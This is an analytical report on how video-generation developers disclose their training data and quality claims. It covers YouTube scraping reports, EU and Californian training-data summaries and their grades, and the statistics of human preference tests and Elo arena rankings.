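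Zheng and colleagues also removed one property, such as colour, from every caption while leaving the videos unchanged. The videos contained all ten colours equally often, but the trained models still drifted towards particular colours. Models that differed only in their random starting point drifted towards different ones. Direction of movement stayed balanced, because the captions still gave each letter's start and end positions.

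This result is relevant to the lighter skin tones that Google observed in Veo 3's videos when the prompt doesn't mention race. Perhaps the training videos showed more light-skinned people. But captions that seldom mention skin tone could also have caused the skew, even if the videos were balanced. Depending on the cause, the developer would have to collect different footage or write different captions. Google reports that it analysed the training data for representation but doesn't publish the findings, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

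The Shanghai researchers used their pipeline to test whether strict filtering makes a better model. They trained small copies of Wan from scratch, some on about 580,000 different clips of mixed quality, used once each, and others on about 290,000 clips that had passed the filters, used twice each. On VBench, an automatic benchmark for video generators, the models trained on unfiltered clips averaged 60.64 and those trained on filtered clips averaged 59.74. The unfiltered set scored higher in all three runs. The models were at too early a stage to produce coherent videos, so full training might reverse the order. Still, the "rigorous filtering" that OpenAI mentions in the Sora 2 card isn't evidence of a better model unless readers know what was removed.

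Filters can also weaken a model. The Shanghai pipeline discards clips with a lot of on-screen text, and Ryu and Han detect text to crop it out. Both steps leave fewer signs, labels and subtitles in the training data. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini Omni Flash lists accurate text as a remaining challenge. A text filter may be part of the reason, but the card doesn't state whether Google used one.

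### What outsiders have found out

Some facts about the sources of training videos became public because a journalist asked. In June 2025, less than a month after Google published the Veo 3 card, the broadcaster CNBC reported that Google was training its models, including Veo 3, on YouTube videos. CNBC cited a person who was not authorised to speak. PetaPixel's *YouTubers Surprised That Google Uses Their Videos to Train AI Models* (2025) reports that Google then confirmed it trains its AI on YouTube videos, but only on a subset and under its agreements with creators and media companies.

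Google's confirmation is strong evidence, but it is vague. It seems to cover Google's AI in general, and the mention of Veo 3 came from CNBC's source. A "subset" could be almost any share of the roughly 20 billion videos on YouTube. Experts told CNBC that 1% would be about 2.3 billion minutes, or 38 million hours. That is about 800 times as much as Ryu and Han's 50 million clips, which come to about 47,000 hours at the minimum length of 3.4 seconds.

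YouTube maintains that it had already disclosed the practice. TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'* points to a YouTube blog post from the previous September, *Our commitment to responsible AI development*. There the company wrote that it uses uploaded content "to improve the product experience", including through AI. Its example of generative AI was automatic dubbing. A creator could have read the whole post without learning that Google might train a video generator on their work. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini Omni Flash, which appeared almost a year after the confirmation, doesn't mention YouTube.

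In July 2024 the technology site 404 Media published leaked spreadsheets from a former Runway employee. Its article *AI Video Generator Runway Trained on Thousands of YouTube Videos Without Permission* describes a company-wide effort to collect training videos for the model that became Gen-3. VentureBeat counted more than 3,900 YouTube channels in the published copy, and at least 177 accounts on a sheet headed "high_camera_movement". According to Engadget's *AI video startup Runway reportedly trained on 'thousands' of YouTube videos*, the files also listed 14 sources outside YouTube, including piracy sites for films and anime. One sheet paired search words with notes on what staff had found, such as "Lots of movie clips" for "superhero".

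The former employee told 404 Media that a crawler then downloaded all the videos from the listed channels, using proxy servers so that Google would not block it. The spreadsheets resemble the query-based collection in Ryu and Han's report, so they are plausible as working documents. But they show what staff wanted to collect, which may differ from what the model was trained on. 404 Media cautioned that Runway may not have copied some channels or may have filtered out videos later. Runway did not answer Engadget's questions before publication.

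404 Media also prompted Gen-3 with the names of YouTubers on the list, and it produced people who closely resembled them. The same prompts in the older Gen-2, which Runway had trained before the collection effort, produced unrelated people, such as generic men in suits. This difference makes coincidence much less likely, but Gen-3 could still have learned the faces from copies elsewhere or been better at linking names with faces. After 404 Media asked Runway about the results, Gen-3 stopped producing the likenesses, so nobody could repeat the test. The leak concerns a model from 2024 and isn't evidence about the data for Gen-4.5.

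A third method starts from public datasets. Alex Reisner, a reporter at The Atlantic, examined collections of clips from which the compilers had removed titles and channel names. Tubefilter's *AI is trained on YouTube videos* (2025) explains that Reisner extracted the identifiers that remained in the files and looked them up on YouTube. The collections contained at least 33,000 videos from the BBC and nearly 50,000 from TED. The Greek journalism organisation iMEdD reports a total of at least 15 million videos in more than a dozen datasets that companies including Meta, Tencent, ByteDance and Runway had compiled or used.

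The Atlantic built a search tool that lets anyone check whether a particular video is in one of these datasets. beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025) reproduces the magazine's warning that a company may have left out some videos when it trained a product. The tool also can't search private collections, such as the "curated, internal datasets" that Runway says it uses.

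Outsiders have had to infer where Sora's training videos came from. In April 2024, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said that training Sora on YouTube videos would be a "clear violation" of the site's terms, but that he didn't know whether OpenAI had done so (Fortune, 2024). A month later, an interviewer asked OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, whether it had. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Again Refuses to Say if It Used Your Content* (2024) quotes the exchange, in which Lightcap did not answer and instead talked about the need for a "content ID system for AI" that would let creators see where their work goes.

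The Washington Post tried to infer what Sora was trained on from the videos it generates. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Is OpenAI's Video-Generating Tool 'Sora' Scraping Unauthorized YouTube Clips?*, reporters generated hundreds of clips in 2025. Simple prompts such as "universal studios intro" were often enough to produce close imitations of studio logos, the Netflix series *Wednesday* and the game *Minecraft*. Some clips carried the marks of TikTok, the Amazon streaming site Twitch and the National Basketball Association. AI researchers told the Post that Sora's ability to re-create such specific images suggests some version of the originals was in its training data.

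The tests don't show where OpenAI got the material. Fans upload scenes from television series to many sites, and TikTok puts its logo on clips that people download and post elsewhere. Netflix and Twitch said they had no partnership with OpenAI for training content, which rules out one legitimate source but not others. Tests like these can suggest that a model was trained on a video, but they can't show that it wasn't. If Sora had failed to imitate *Wednesday*, a filter could have blocked the prompt, or the model could have been trained on the series without memorising it.

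The Post's article also cites a study, co-written by MIT researcher Joanna Materzynska, which found that more than 70% of the public video datasets common in AI research contained material scraped from YouTube. OpenAI's card lists "industry-standard machine learning datasets" among Sora's sources. If OpenAI had picked three such datasets at random, the chance that none contained YouTube videos would have been less than 3%. OpenAI presumably didn't pick at random and could have removed those clips, so the calculation only gives grounds to suspect that Sora was trained on YouTube videos.

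A single resemblance is much weaker evidence. Marques Brownlee, who reviews technology on YouTube, asked Sora for a video of a reviewer discussing a phone and noticed a plant on the desk very like the one in dozens of his videos. Windows Central reported that Brownlee told viewers it might be a coincidence. Vermillio, a company that sells protection against the misuse of likenesses, has reported similarity scores above 90% between some AI-generated videos and human-made originals. Such a score means little unless readers know how often two unrelated videos on the same subject score as high.

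### Why developers stay silent, and what creators reply

When the news site TechCrunch asked Runway co-founder Anastasis Germanidis about Gen-3's training data, he mentioned only internal datasets. TechCrunch's *Runway's new video-generating AI, Gen-3, offers improved controls* (2024) gives two explanations for such answers: companies see training data as a competitive advantage, and naming copyrighted sources can invite lawsuits. These explanations are the reporter's, not Runway's.

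Competition is a stronger reason to withhold details about data than about architecture. A former Runway employee described a company-wide effort to find good channels, and a rival with the finished list could have skipped that work. But a rival would gain little from knowing the data's cut-off date or the share of video that was licensed.

A copyright holder who sues has to make a plausible case that the company copied particular works, and a published source list would give them the evidence to do so. Disclosure can therefore be costly even for a company that expects to win in court. When the Post's article appeared, nobody had brought a copyright suit over the data behind Sora. OpenAI told the Post that it trains on publicly available data "consistent with fair use", the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Nvidia, Meta and Amazon also defended their use of YouTube-based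 data as proper when The Atlantic asked. Tubefilter notes that a court had already dismissed one creator's case against Nvidia.

The risk of lawsuits explains why companies don't disclose their sources, but it doesn't justify the secrecy to the people whose videos they may have used. The more a source list would help a copyright holder in court, the more that person loses when the company withholds it. Legal risk is also a weaker reason for Google than for OpenAI or Runway, because creators grant YouTube a broad licence when they upload. Google has publicly admitted training on YouTube videos, so omitting this from its model cards no longer hides much from a potential plaintiff.

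Creators dispute that the licence covers AI training. *Google trains Veo AI on YouTube videos, creators object* (Gülen, 2025) quotes the lawyer Mark Lezama, who thinks they could argue that they did not grant Google such a licence by accepting YouTube's terms. Melissa Hunter of Family Video Network points out that tools like Veo didn't exist when she accepted YouTube's terms. Google also relies on fair use, which would make a licence unnecessary, but OpenAI and Runway can raise that defence too. YouTube's objection to scraping by other companies is contractual, based on its terms of service.

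Many creators learned from the press that Google was training on YouTube videos. PetaPixel reports that YouTube lets them stop other companies, such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, from training on their videos, but not Google. Refusing may not help much if a company uses a dataset that someone else has already scraped. Tubefilter suggests putting watermarks or captions over the picture, since developers don't want them in generated videos. This might work against a pipeline that discards clips with too much text, but a pipeline that crops the text out could still use the rest of the picture.

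Some creators would accept payment for their footage. Gülen reports that Aaron de Azevedo, who runs 20 channels, received about $9,000 for 30 terabytes of footage in an AI deal, or about $300 a terabyte. A creator who doesn't know whether a developer already has their videos will find it hard to negotiate such a price.

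## What do disclosure laws add, and who complies?

Midjourney trained its image and video models on more than a million hours of video. It disclosed this in March 2026 because the EU's template for training-content summaries asks every developer to choose a size range. OpenAI and Google give no comparable figure in their voluntary statements on Sora, Sora 2, Veo 3 and Gemini Omni Flash. The template also asks which websites the developer copied from, and Midjourney answered ".com, .org, and .net".

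### Which video models the EU rule covers

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act applies only to general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, an indicative test is whether a model was trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. By the estimate based on Sand.ai's figures, MAGI-2's training used almost seven times that much compute. Ryu and Han's model used about two-thirds of the threshold, so a small team can train a respectable video model without having to file anything under this provision.

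Outsiders can't apply the test to Veo 3.1, Gemini Omni or Sora 2, because Google and OpenAI don't publish the necessary figures. But at the rate Ryu and Han paid, $10^{23}$ FLOP would cost about $230,000, and both companies very likely spent at least that much on computing for a leading generator.

The developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content by the day it places the model on the EU market. This includes developers of free and open-source models, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Google released Veo 3 in May 2025, so it probably has until the 2027 deadline to publish that model's summary. It released Veo 3.1 in October 2025, after the duty began.

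For the first year, developers who ignored the rule faced no penalty. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, the maximum would be more than $10 billion.

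### What the template asks

The template begins with the developer's name, the models the summary covers, any existing model they build on, and the date they reached the EU market. The developer then ticks one of three size ranges for each kind of data. For video, the ranges are under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours, and over 1 million hours. The cutoffs are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens for text.

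These ranges are very wide. Ryu and Han's 50 million clips would fall in the middle range for video, whether they lasted 47,000 hours in total or 420,000. A developer that used 1% of YouTube, or about 38 million hours, would tick the same box as one that used 1.1 million hours. Developers are also asked on the template for the latest date on which they collected data. OpenAI and Google left this date out of all four of their voluntary statements.

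The longest part of the template covers the sources of the data:

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, meaning those with more than 3% of the public data of their kind |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether the developer used any, and what kinds |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already public; otherwise a general description |
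| Scraped data | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, collection period, types of website, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the developer used prompts or data from its other services, and which services |
| AI-generated data | Names of the models that generated it |
| Anything else | A description in words |

The final part covers how the developer respected copyright owners' opt-outs from AI training and removed illegal content, such as images of child abuse.

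The question about domains may be the most useful one for copyright holders. The Commission asks for names such as "example.com", ranked by how much content the developer took from each. A company that scraped a million domains would have to list the top 100,000. Small and medium-sized companies have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that developers were unsure how far the requirement reached.

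Even a complete list of domains would often reveal little about whose videos a developer used. A broadcaster that hosts its own programmes could look for its domain, but a YouTuber would find only "youtube.com", because the Commission doesn't require developers to identify channels or individual works. It only recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list.

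The template also omits which models described the training data, although this matters a lot for video quality. Developers only have to name the models that generated training data. Google therefore wouldn't have to disclose in a summary that Gemini captioned Veo's training videos, but it has disclosed this voluntarily.

The YouTube videos Google trains on would probably count as user data, which covers everything a company collects through its own services, including "content platforms". But the Commission excludes data that users license through commercial agreements. For licensed data, a developer has to say only whether it used any and what kinds. Google says it trains on YouTube videos under its agreements with creators and media companies. If it treated those agreements as commercial licences, it could report the videos by ticking two boxes, without naming YouTube.

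### How Midjourney and Google answered

Midjourney (2026) dated its summary 17 March 2026, the day it says the models entered the EU market. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, which includes language and image models. Google doesn't name Veo or Gemini Omni there, but its answers show how it interprets the same questions.

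| Question | Midjourney, image and video models | Google, Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | No names; "a wide variety of data" online | No names; educational, government, legal and research sectors |
| Names of crawlers | Withheld as confidential | Link to a public list |
| Top domains | ".com, .org, and .net", plus "other global sites" | Types of website, no domains |
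| Latest data | Datasets used as late as March 2026 | January 2025 |
| User data | Text and images from users' interactions with the model | Chats with Gemini, given as an example |

Midjourney's ticked boxes are more informative than its written answers. Developers have to tick the kinds of data they obtained from each source. Midjourney ticked text and images for public datasets, licensed data, other private datasets, user data and AI-generated data, but it ticked video only for scraped data. All of its video therefore came from crawling websites, unless it came from the unspecified datasets that Midjourney "acquired through its business operations". Midjourney doesn't write this anywhere, and its description of the scraped material mentions only images and their text.

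A million hours is more than twice the upper estimate for Ryu and Han's clips. At the token rate of their low-resolution clips, a million hours would be about 10.6 trillion tokens, compared with the 4 trillion that Sand.ai reports for MAGI-2. This comparison is rough because each model converts video into tokens differently.

Two answers in Midjourney's summary are hard to reconcile. The company reports more than 1 billion images but less than 1 billion tokens of text, including image captions. A token is a word or part of a word, so the average image would have less than one word of caption. Most images may have had no caption, or Midjourney may have counted captions as part of the image data. It may also have ticked the wrong box. Readers can find this problem from a single page of the summary.

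Midjourney also says its crawlers obey robots.txt, a file in which website owners can tell crawlers to stay away. Later in the summary, it says it honoured these files "where appropriate", but doesn't explain what it considered appropriate. It hasn't signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which includes commitments on opt-outs.

The Commission expects a developer that trains a model on significant new data to update its summary at least every six months. Midjourney describes its models as "continuously trained", so an update may have been due in September 2026, but the public summary is still the first version.

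Google was late with its summary. It put Gemini 3 Pro on the EU market in November 2025 but dated the first version of the summary 2 July 2026, a month before enforcement began. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article, had reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI had published no summaries.

The Commission also wants each summary to specify the models it covers, but Google writes that the family includes models "such as" the seven it lists, so it is unclear whether Gemini Omni belongs to the family. Google's answer on user data doesn't mention YouTube and gives chats with Gemini as its only example.

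Copyright holders may struggle to show that a developer trained on their work if the developer doesn't name its sources, as a court case from November 2026 illustrates. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over a chatbot's use of its news articles, and a Hungarian court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the Court of Justice's adviser concluded that the questions about AI training were hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. The Court of Justice doesn't have to follow this advice. The case concerns text, but a film studio would face the same difficulty if it couldn't show that a developer had used its videos.

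### The grades

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades the summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They turned the template into 242 questions, 46 of them about scraped data, and weighted each from 1 to 25 by how much the answer matters.

Each summary gets one grade for transparency, which combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and another for usefulness, meaning how easily people can find, understand and act on the information. The researchers calculate both as a percentage of the maximum points. If a section had only two questions, with weights of 25 and 1, a developer would get 96% for satisfying only the first and 4% for satisfying only the second.

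The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives these results for video models:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | C+ | B+ |
| Seedance 2.5 | C | D+ |
| Seedance 2.0 | C | D+ |
| Midjourney's image and video models | D | D+ |
| MiniMax H3 | Not yet graded | Not yet graded |
| Veo 3.1 | No summary found | No summary found |
| Gemini Omni | No summary found | No summary found |
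| Sora 2 | No summary found | No summary found |

A grade of C means a score of 50 to 59, D+ means 40 to 49, and D means 25 to 39. Midjourney's summary and the one for Microsoft's language model Phi-4 share the lowest transparency grade among the 64 summaries the lab has graded.

ByteDance's summaries got poor grades, but they still add information about its training data. Its technical paper, *Seedance 2.0*, omits the data, and *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, a news article about the model, lists the data and training methods as undisclosed. The summaries got half of the points for transparency, so ByteDance must have answered a good part of a template that is entirely about data. The lower grade for usefulness suggests that copyright holders can't do much with the answers.

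Adobe scored higher on usefulness than on transparency. It earned more than 80% of the usefulness points, about twice Midjourney's share, so a company that sells a video generator can write a useful summary.

The grades depend on the researchers' judgement, since the researchers chose the weights. The grades also measure how well a developer filled in the template, not whether its answers were true. Blankvoort and colleagues explain in *Methodology* (2026) that they assume an answer is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it. Midjourney would probably have received a better grade if it had listed a thousand plausible but false domains.

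### The missing summaries

The AI Accountability Lab found no summary for 46 models that it believes need one. It calls this analysis preliminary and asks readers to send in any summaries it has missed. According to Kieran Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, there is no single register and each company publishes its own summaries, so a search can easily miss some.

Still, OpenAI has published a summary for its image generator, GPT Images 2.0, and Google has published summaries for Gemma 4 and the Gemini 3 Pro family. Both companies therefore know how to fill in the template, which makes the lack of summaries for their video models harder to excuse.

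OpenAI closed Sora 2 in April 2026, a little over three months before the AI Office could impose fines. If OpenAI had placed the model on the EU market, it should have published a summary at launch. That summary would still help copyright holders who want to know whether OpenAI used their videos, but regulators may prefer to focus on models that people can still use.

Runway, Kuaishou, Alibaba and Sand.ai don't appear on any of the lab's lists, and xAI appears only for a voice model and the language model Grok 4.5. This doesn't mean that their video generators comply, because the lab may not have examined them yet or may have decided that they don't need a summary.

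Many more companies comply than at the start of the year. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, after what they call an exhaustive search. The lab has now found 80. Google's date of 2 July suggests that approaching enforcement contributed to the increase, although some of the 80 cover models that didn't exist in January.

### The AI Office's inquiry

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in dealings with the regulator, describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative".

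The European Commission sent some requests about the security of the most advanced models, and others asking more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

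Virkkunen didn't name the companies. OpenAI and Google didn't immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had received requests. If the lab's list of missing summaries is right, both companies would fit Virkkunen's description, but so would many others.

If a company ignores a request, the Commission sends another, and can then fine the company for failing to answer. The Commission can also order a company to correct its summary. The larger fine, up to 3% of turnover, is the last resort. The AI Accountability Lab still describes the investigation as under way.

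The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the template properly, but it doesn't check whether the developer trained on a particular work. A copyright holder who suspects that a summary is misleading would have to go to court or mediation.

### State laws in the United States

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available in the state to post a high-level summary of their training data. The law has no computing threshold, so it also covers video models too small for the EU rule. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of items, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it, but it doesn't have to list domain names.

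Midjourney (2026) posted a filing of about a page, last updated on 20 January. The filing says the company's datasets contain "billions of images, text, and audiovisual content" but does not specify how much of this is video. A more precise figure appeared two months later in the EU summary.

Midjourney admits in its Californian filing, but not in its European one, that its data includes material that "may be protected by copyright and is used under fair use". AB 2013 includes a direct question about copyrighted works and the EU template does not, so the two laws together produce a fuller account than either alone. The filings show that Midjourney trained on scraped video and relies on fair use for at least some of its data, but they don't show how much of the video is copyrighted.

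The dates also differ. In California, Midjourney says it began collecting data in 2022, but in the EU it gives the crawling period as "2023 to present". Both could be true if the earlier data came from public datasets, or if the newer models use only material crawled since 2023.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. That is about 150 times the estimate for MAGI-2 and 30 times the higher estimate for Movie Gen, so the laws probably don't cover any model built only to generate video.

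A video generator built on a large language model could be an exception, because SB 53 also counts the computing used to train the underlying model. Google DeepMind doesn't disclose enough about Gemini Omni for outsiders to tell whether it is one. Even then, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through such means as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A developer could therefore comply fully without publishing anything about fake videos of real people.

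### Are training sources a trade secret?

Developers object to all these data laws, arguing that their choice of training material is a trade secret. When the EU adopted its rules, Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called training data "one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets". In December 2025, xAI sued to stop AB 2013, claiming that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and violates its right to free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

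The AI Act mentions developers' need to protect trade secrets, and the European Commission says in its explanatory notice that it took this into account when it wrote the template. Developers don't have to disclose individual works, the exact mix of sources, or how they select and process their data. They have to disclose very little about licensed data, because the copyright holders signed the contracts and already know about the use, but more about scraped data, because its owners usually have no such contract.

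The template's wide size ranges and short questions already protect companies' confidential information, so confidentiality is a weak reason to leave required fields empty or refuse to name a domain. Midjourney was entitled to withhold the names of private datasets that weren't publicly known. It also cited confidentiality for the names of crawlers, although the template makes no such exception for them.

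The argument for keeping domains secret is especially weak for video. A list of domains with "youtube.com" at the top would not have saved a rival any work, whereas the leaked Runway spreadsheets could have, because they named individual channels.

Open Future, a European group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, thinks the Commission protected developers too much. Before the template existed, Open Future (2024) argued that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for secrecy. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it complained that the AI Office had settled for broad ranges instead of the precise figures it had proposed. Later, in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, it criticised major developers for failing to meet even this weaker standard.

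The criticism of the ranges is convincing for video. A developer could report its total to the nearest 100,000 hours without revealing where any of the footage came from, and readers could distinguish a collection of 20,000 hours from one of 900,000. Precise shares for each source would be more sensitive, because rivals could learn something from them about how the model was trained.

Some companies disclose more than Midjourney without apparent harm. Getty Images (2026) names Bria Fibo Lite as the model its image generator builds on and links to that model's summary. Bria received a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness for its FIBO model. But Getty and Bria market their generators as trained on licensed pictures, so listing their sources is unlikely to get them sued. Nvidia is a better test because it has already faced a creator's lawsuit, and it still received a B for transparency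 for its Nemotron language models.

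## Can outsiders check the stated capabilities and limitations?

Outsiders can't search a developer's training data, but they can generate videos with most commercial models, so claims about quality should be among the easiest to check. How easy depends largely on how the developer words them. Google writes in the Veo 3 card that the model can "convincingly simulate real-world physics". A clip of water running uphill wouldn't disprove this, because Google doesn't specify how often the simulation should be convincing.

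### Google's comparison of Veo 3 with its rivals

The card describes the design of Google's quality test fairly well. Human raters compared Veo 3's clips head to head with those of named rivals, including Movie Gen, Kling 2.0, Sora, Runway Gen-3 and Wan 2.1. Google took the prompts from MovieGenBench, a public set from Meta, with 1,003 prompts for video alone and 527 for video with sound. For videos that start from a picture, raters compared Veo 3 with four models, including Runway Gen-4, using 355 pairs of images and prompts from VBench.

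The results take up two sentences. Google reports that Veo 3 achieved "state-of-the-art results" and that it performed best on overall preference and on following prompts. The text of the card contains no win rates or share of ties. It doesn't mention how many raters took part, who they were, how many of them judged each pair or how long the clips were. It also gives no margin of error, although readers can estimate one. If one rater judged each of the 1,003 pairs and the models were about equally good, the 95% margin would be:

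$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1003}} \approx 0.031$$

The margin of error would be about three percentage points either way for the largest set, four for the 527 prompts with sound, and five for the 355 image pairs. On the largest set, chance could explain a win rate of 52% but not one of 60%. Google's wording is consistent with either a narrow or a very large lead over the strongest rival.

Google had published percentages for the previous model, Veo 2. Fortune (2024) reported that 59% of raters preferred Veo 2 to Sora Turbo and 27% preferred Sora Turbo, which leaves 14% with no preference. That test used the same 1,003 prompts, with eight-second clips at 720p, according to the news site The Decoder. Trade secrecy can't explain why the Veo 3 card has no such figures, because a rival couldn't use a win rate to work out how to build the model.

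Since the prompts are public, anyone with enough money for clips and raters could run a similar test. But Meta published them seven months before Google released Veo 3, so a developer could have tuned its model on them, and the card doesn't address this possibility.

### Showcase clips

Launch posts rely more on examples than on tests. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) includes a clip of a figure skater doing a triple axel with a cat on her head. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many attempts this took. If Sora 2 succeeded in only 10% of attempts, 20 attempts would still have an 88% chance of producing at least one good clip ($1 - 0.9^{20}$), so readers can't tell from the clip how often the model succeeds.

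A showcase clip is evidence that a model can do a task, but not that it does so reliably. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave Veo 3 twelve attempts at each of 62 tasks. They treated any success as a sign that the model has the ability, and described a task as reliably solved only when the success rate was close to 100%.

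The prompts can also mislead readers. OpenAI publishes the full prompt for a five-second clip of a dragon flying past a glacier. The prompt is several hundred words long and specifies the lens, the filters, the colours of the shadows and the sound of each wingbeat. A customer who types only "a dragon over a glacier" may get a much plainer clip.

Runway illustrates the "physical accuracy" of Gen-4.5 with a cactus person hugging a balloon person until the balloon pops, a diver firing a machine gun on the sea floor, and a parrot balancing on a stack of objects that includes a watermelon and a colander. Most viewers don't know what these scenes should look like, so they would struggle to notice a mistake. A glass falling off a table would be a harder test because most people have seen one fall.

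### Arenas and Elo scores

In an arena, people watch two clips made from the same prompt, without knowing which models made them, and vote for the one they prefer. The developer doesn't choose the clips, so failures count as well as successes.

Runway and Sand.ai both cite the arena run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The company's *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes the procedure. The test of text-to-video with sound has 1,000 prompts, spread evenly over ten uses, such as advertising and animation, and ten capabilities, such as physics and lip sync. Evaluators can vote only after each clip in a matchup has played for at least eight seconds. About one matchup in five is a check with a clear consensus answer, and the company discards every vote from a session in which the evaluator fails these checks.

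Artificial Analysis screens its evaluators and excludes votes from the general public. A competing site, Arena, lets the public compare models, arguing that wider access brings in more kinds of prompts and more languages. Screening protects better against voters who are careless or favour a particular company, but outsiders then have to trust Artificial Analysis's choice of evaluators.

The votes become Elo scores, a type of rating that originated in chess. If models A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the share of comparisons that A should win is:

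$$P(A\ \text{beats}\ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Artificial Analysis calculates its Elo scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each video model a strength $s$ and predicts that A beats B with probability $s_A/(s_A + s_B)$. A program finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. The Elo score is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant. Equal scores therefore imply that each model has a 50% chance of winning a vote between them, a lead of 100 points implies a 64% chance for the leader, and a lead of 400 implies 91%.

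If Artificial Analysis added 500 points to every score, the predicted win rates would stay the same, so the company has to set one model's score arbitrarily. In the current version of its text-to-video test, it sets Kling 3.0 at exactly 1,000.

Sand.ai reports in *MAGI-2* that the new model scores 1,150.3 and the August preview 998.5, a gain of 151.8 points:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-151.8/400}} \approx 0.71$$

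Viewers should therefore prefer MAGI-2 to its preview in only about 71% of comparisons, although MAGI-2 has four times as many parameters and Sand.ai trained it on three times as much data. The scores are averages over four tasks (generating video from text or from a picture, each with and without sound), so the gain may be much larger on one task than on another. Some of the gain may also come from sharper pictures, because Sand.ai added a step that enlarges clips to 1080p.

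The formula can also convert win rates into a point lead. Excluding raters with no preference, Veo 2's 59% against Sora Turbo's 27% corresponds to a lead of about 136 points. Readers could have made the same conversion for Veo 3 if Google had published its win rates.

A small lead in a ranking shows only a slight viewer preference. The Decoder reported that on 30 November 2025, Gen-4.5 led the text-to-video ranking with 1,247 points, ahead of Veo 3 with 1,226, Kling 2.5 with 1,225 and Sora 2 Pro with 1,206. Runway announced Gen-4.5 the next day as the "world's top-rated video model." Its 21-point lead implies that viewers prefer it to Veo 3 in 53% of comparisons.

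The text of Runway's post gives no margin of error. A more recent ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, gives margins of 13 to 16 points either way, with 5,000 to 8,000 samples per model. These margins let buyers see that the ranking shows no clear difference between Lightricks' LTX-2.5 Pro, which costs $10.20 a minute, and its LTX-2.5 Fast, which costs $7.80. They score 938 and 939, each give or take 14 points. Artificial Analysis warns that the margins may be slightly too narrow, because the calculation assumes every vote is independent although one evaluator casts many.

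Runway's 1,247 also can't be compared directly with MAGI-2's 1,150. On a single scale, those scores would mean that viewers prefer Runway's model from 2025 to MAGI-2 in 64% of comparisons. But MAGI-2's score comes from version 2.1 of the arena, in which Artificial Analysis counts only votes between models on the current list, cast on the current prompts. The scale's fixed point has evidently moved as well. Kling 2.5 had 1,225 points in November 2025 and the later Kling 3.0 now has 1,000, which would mean that viewers preferred the older model 79% of the time if the scale were unchanged. Runway's score also covers one task, while MAGI-2's averages four.

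The MAGI-2 preview's score varies with the ranking used. In August 2026, the model had 1,100 points on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, about 100 more than the 998.5 that Sand.ai now gives for it. Comparing Gen-4.5 with MAGI-2 would require scores for both from the same leaderboard version and the same task.

Outsiders can check an Elo score while the ranking is online, but the score must be reported with a date, a version and a task. Runway's post still describes Gen-4.5 in the present tense as ranked first, although it now dates the chart to 30 November 2025.

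### What developers admit

An arena measures which clip people prefer, so a beautiful clip of an impossible event can win. Customers who need realistic movement therefore have to read what developers write about limitations.

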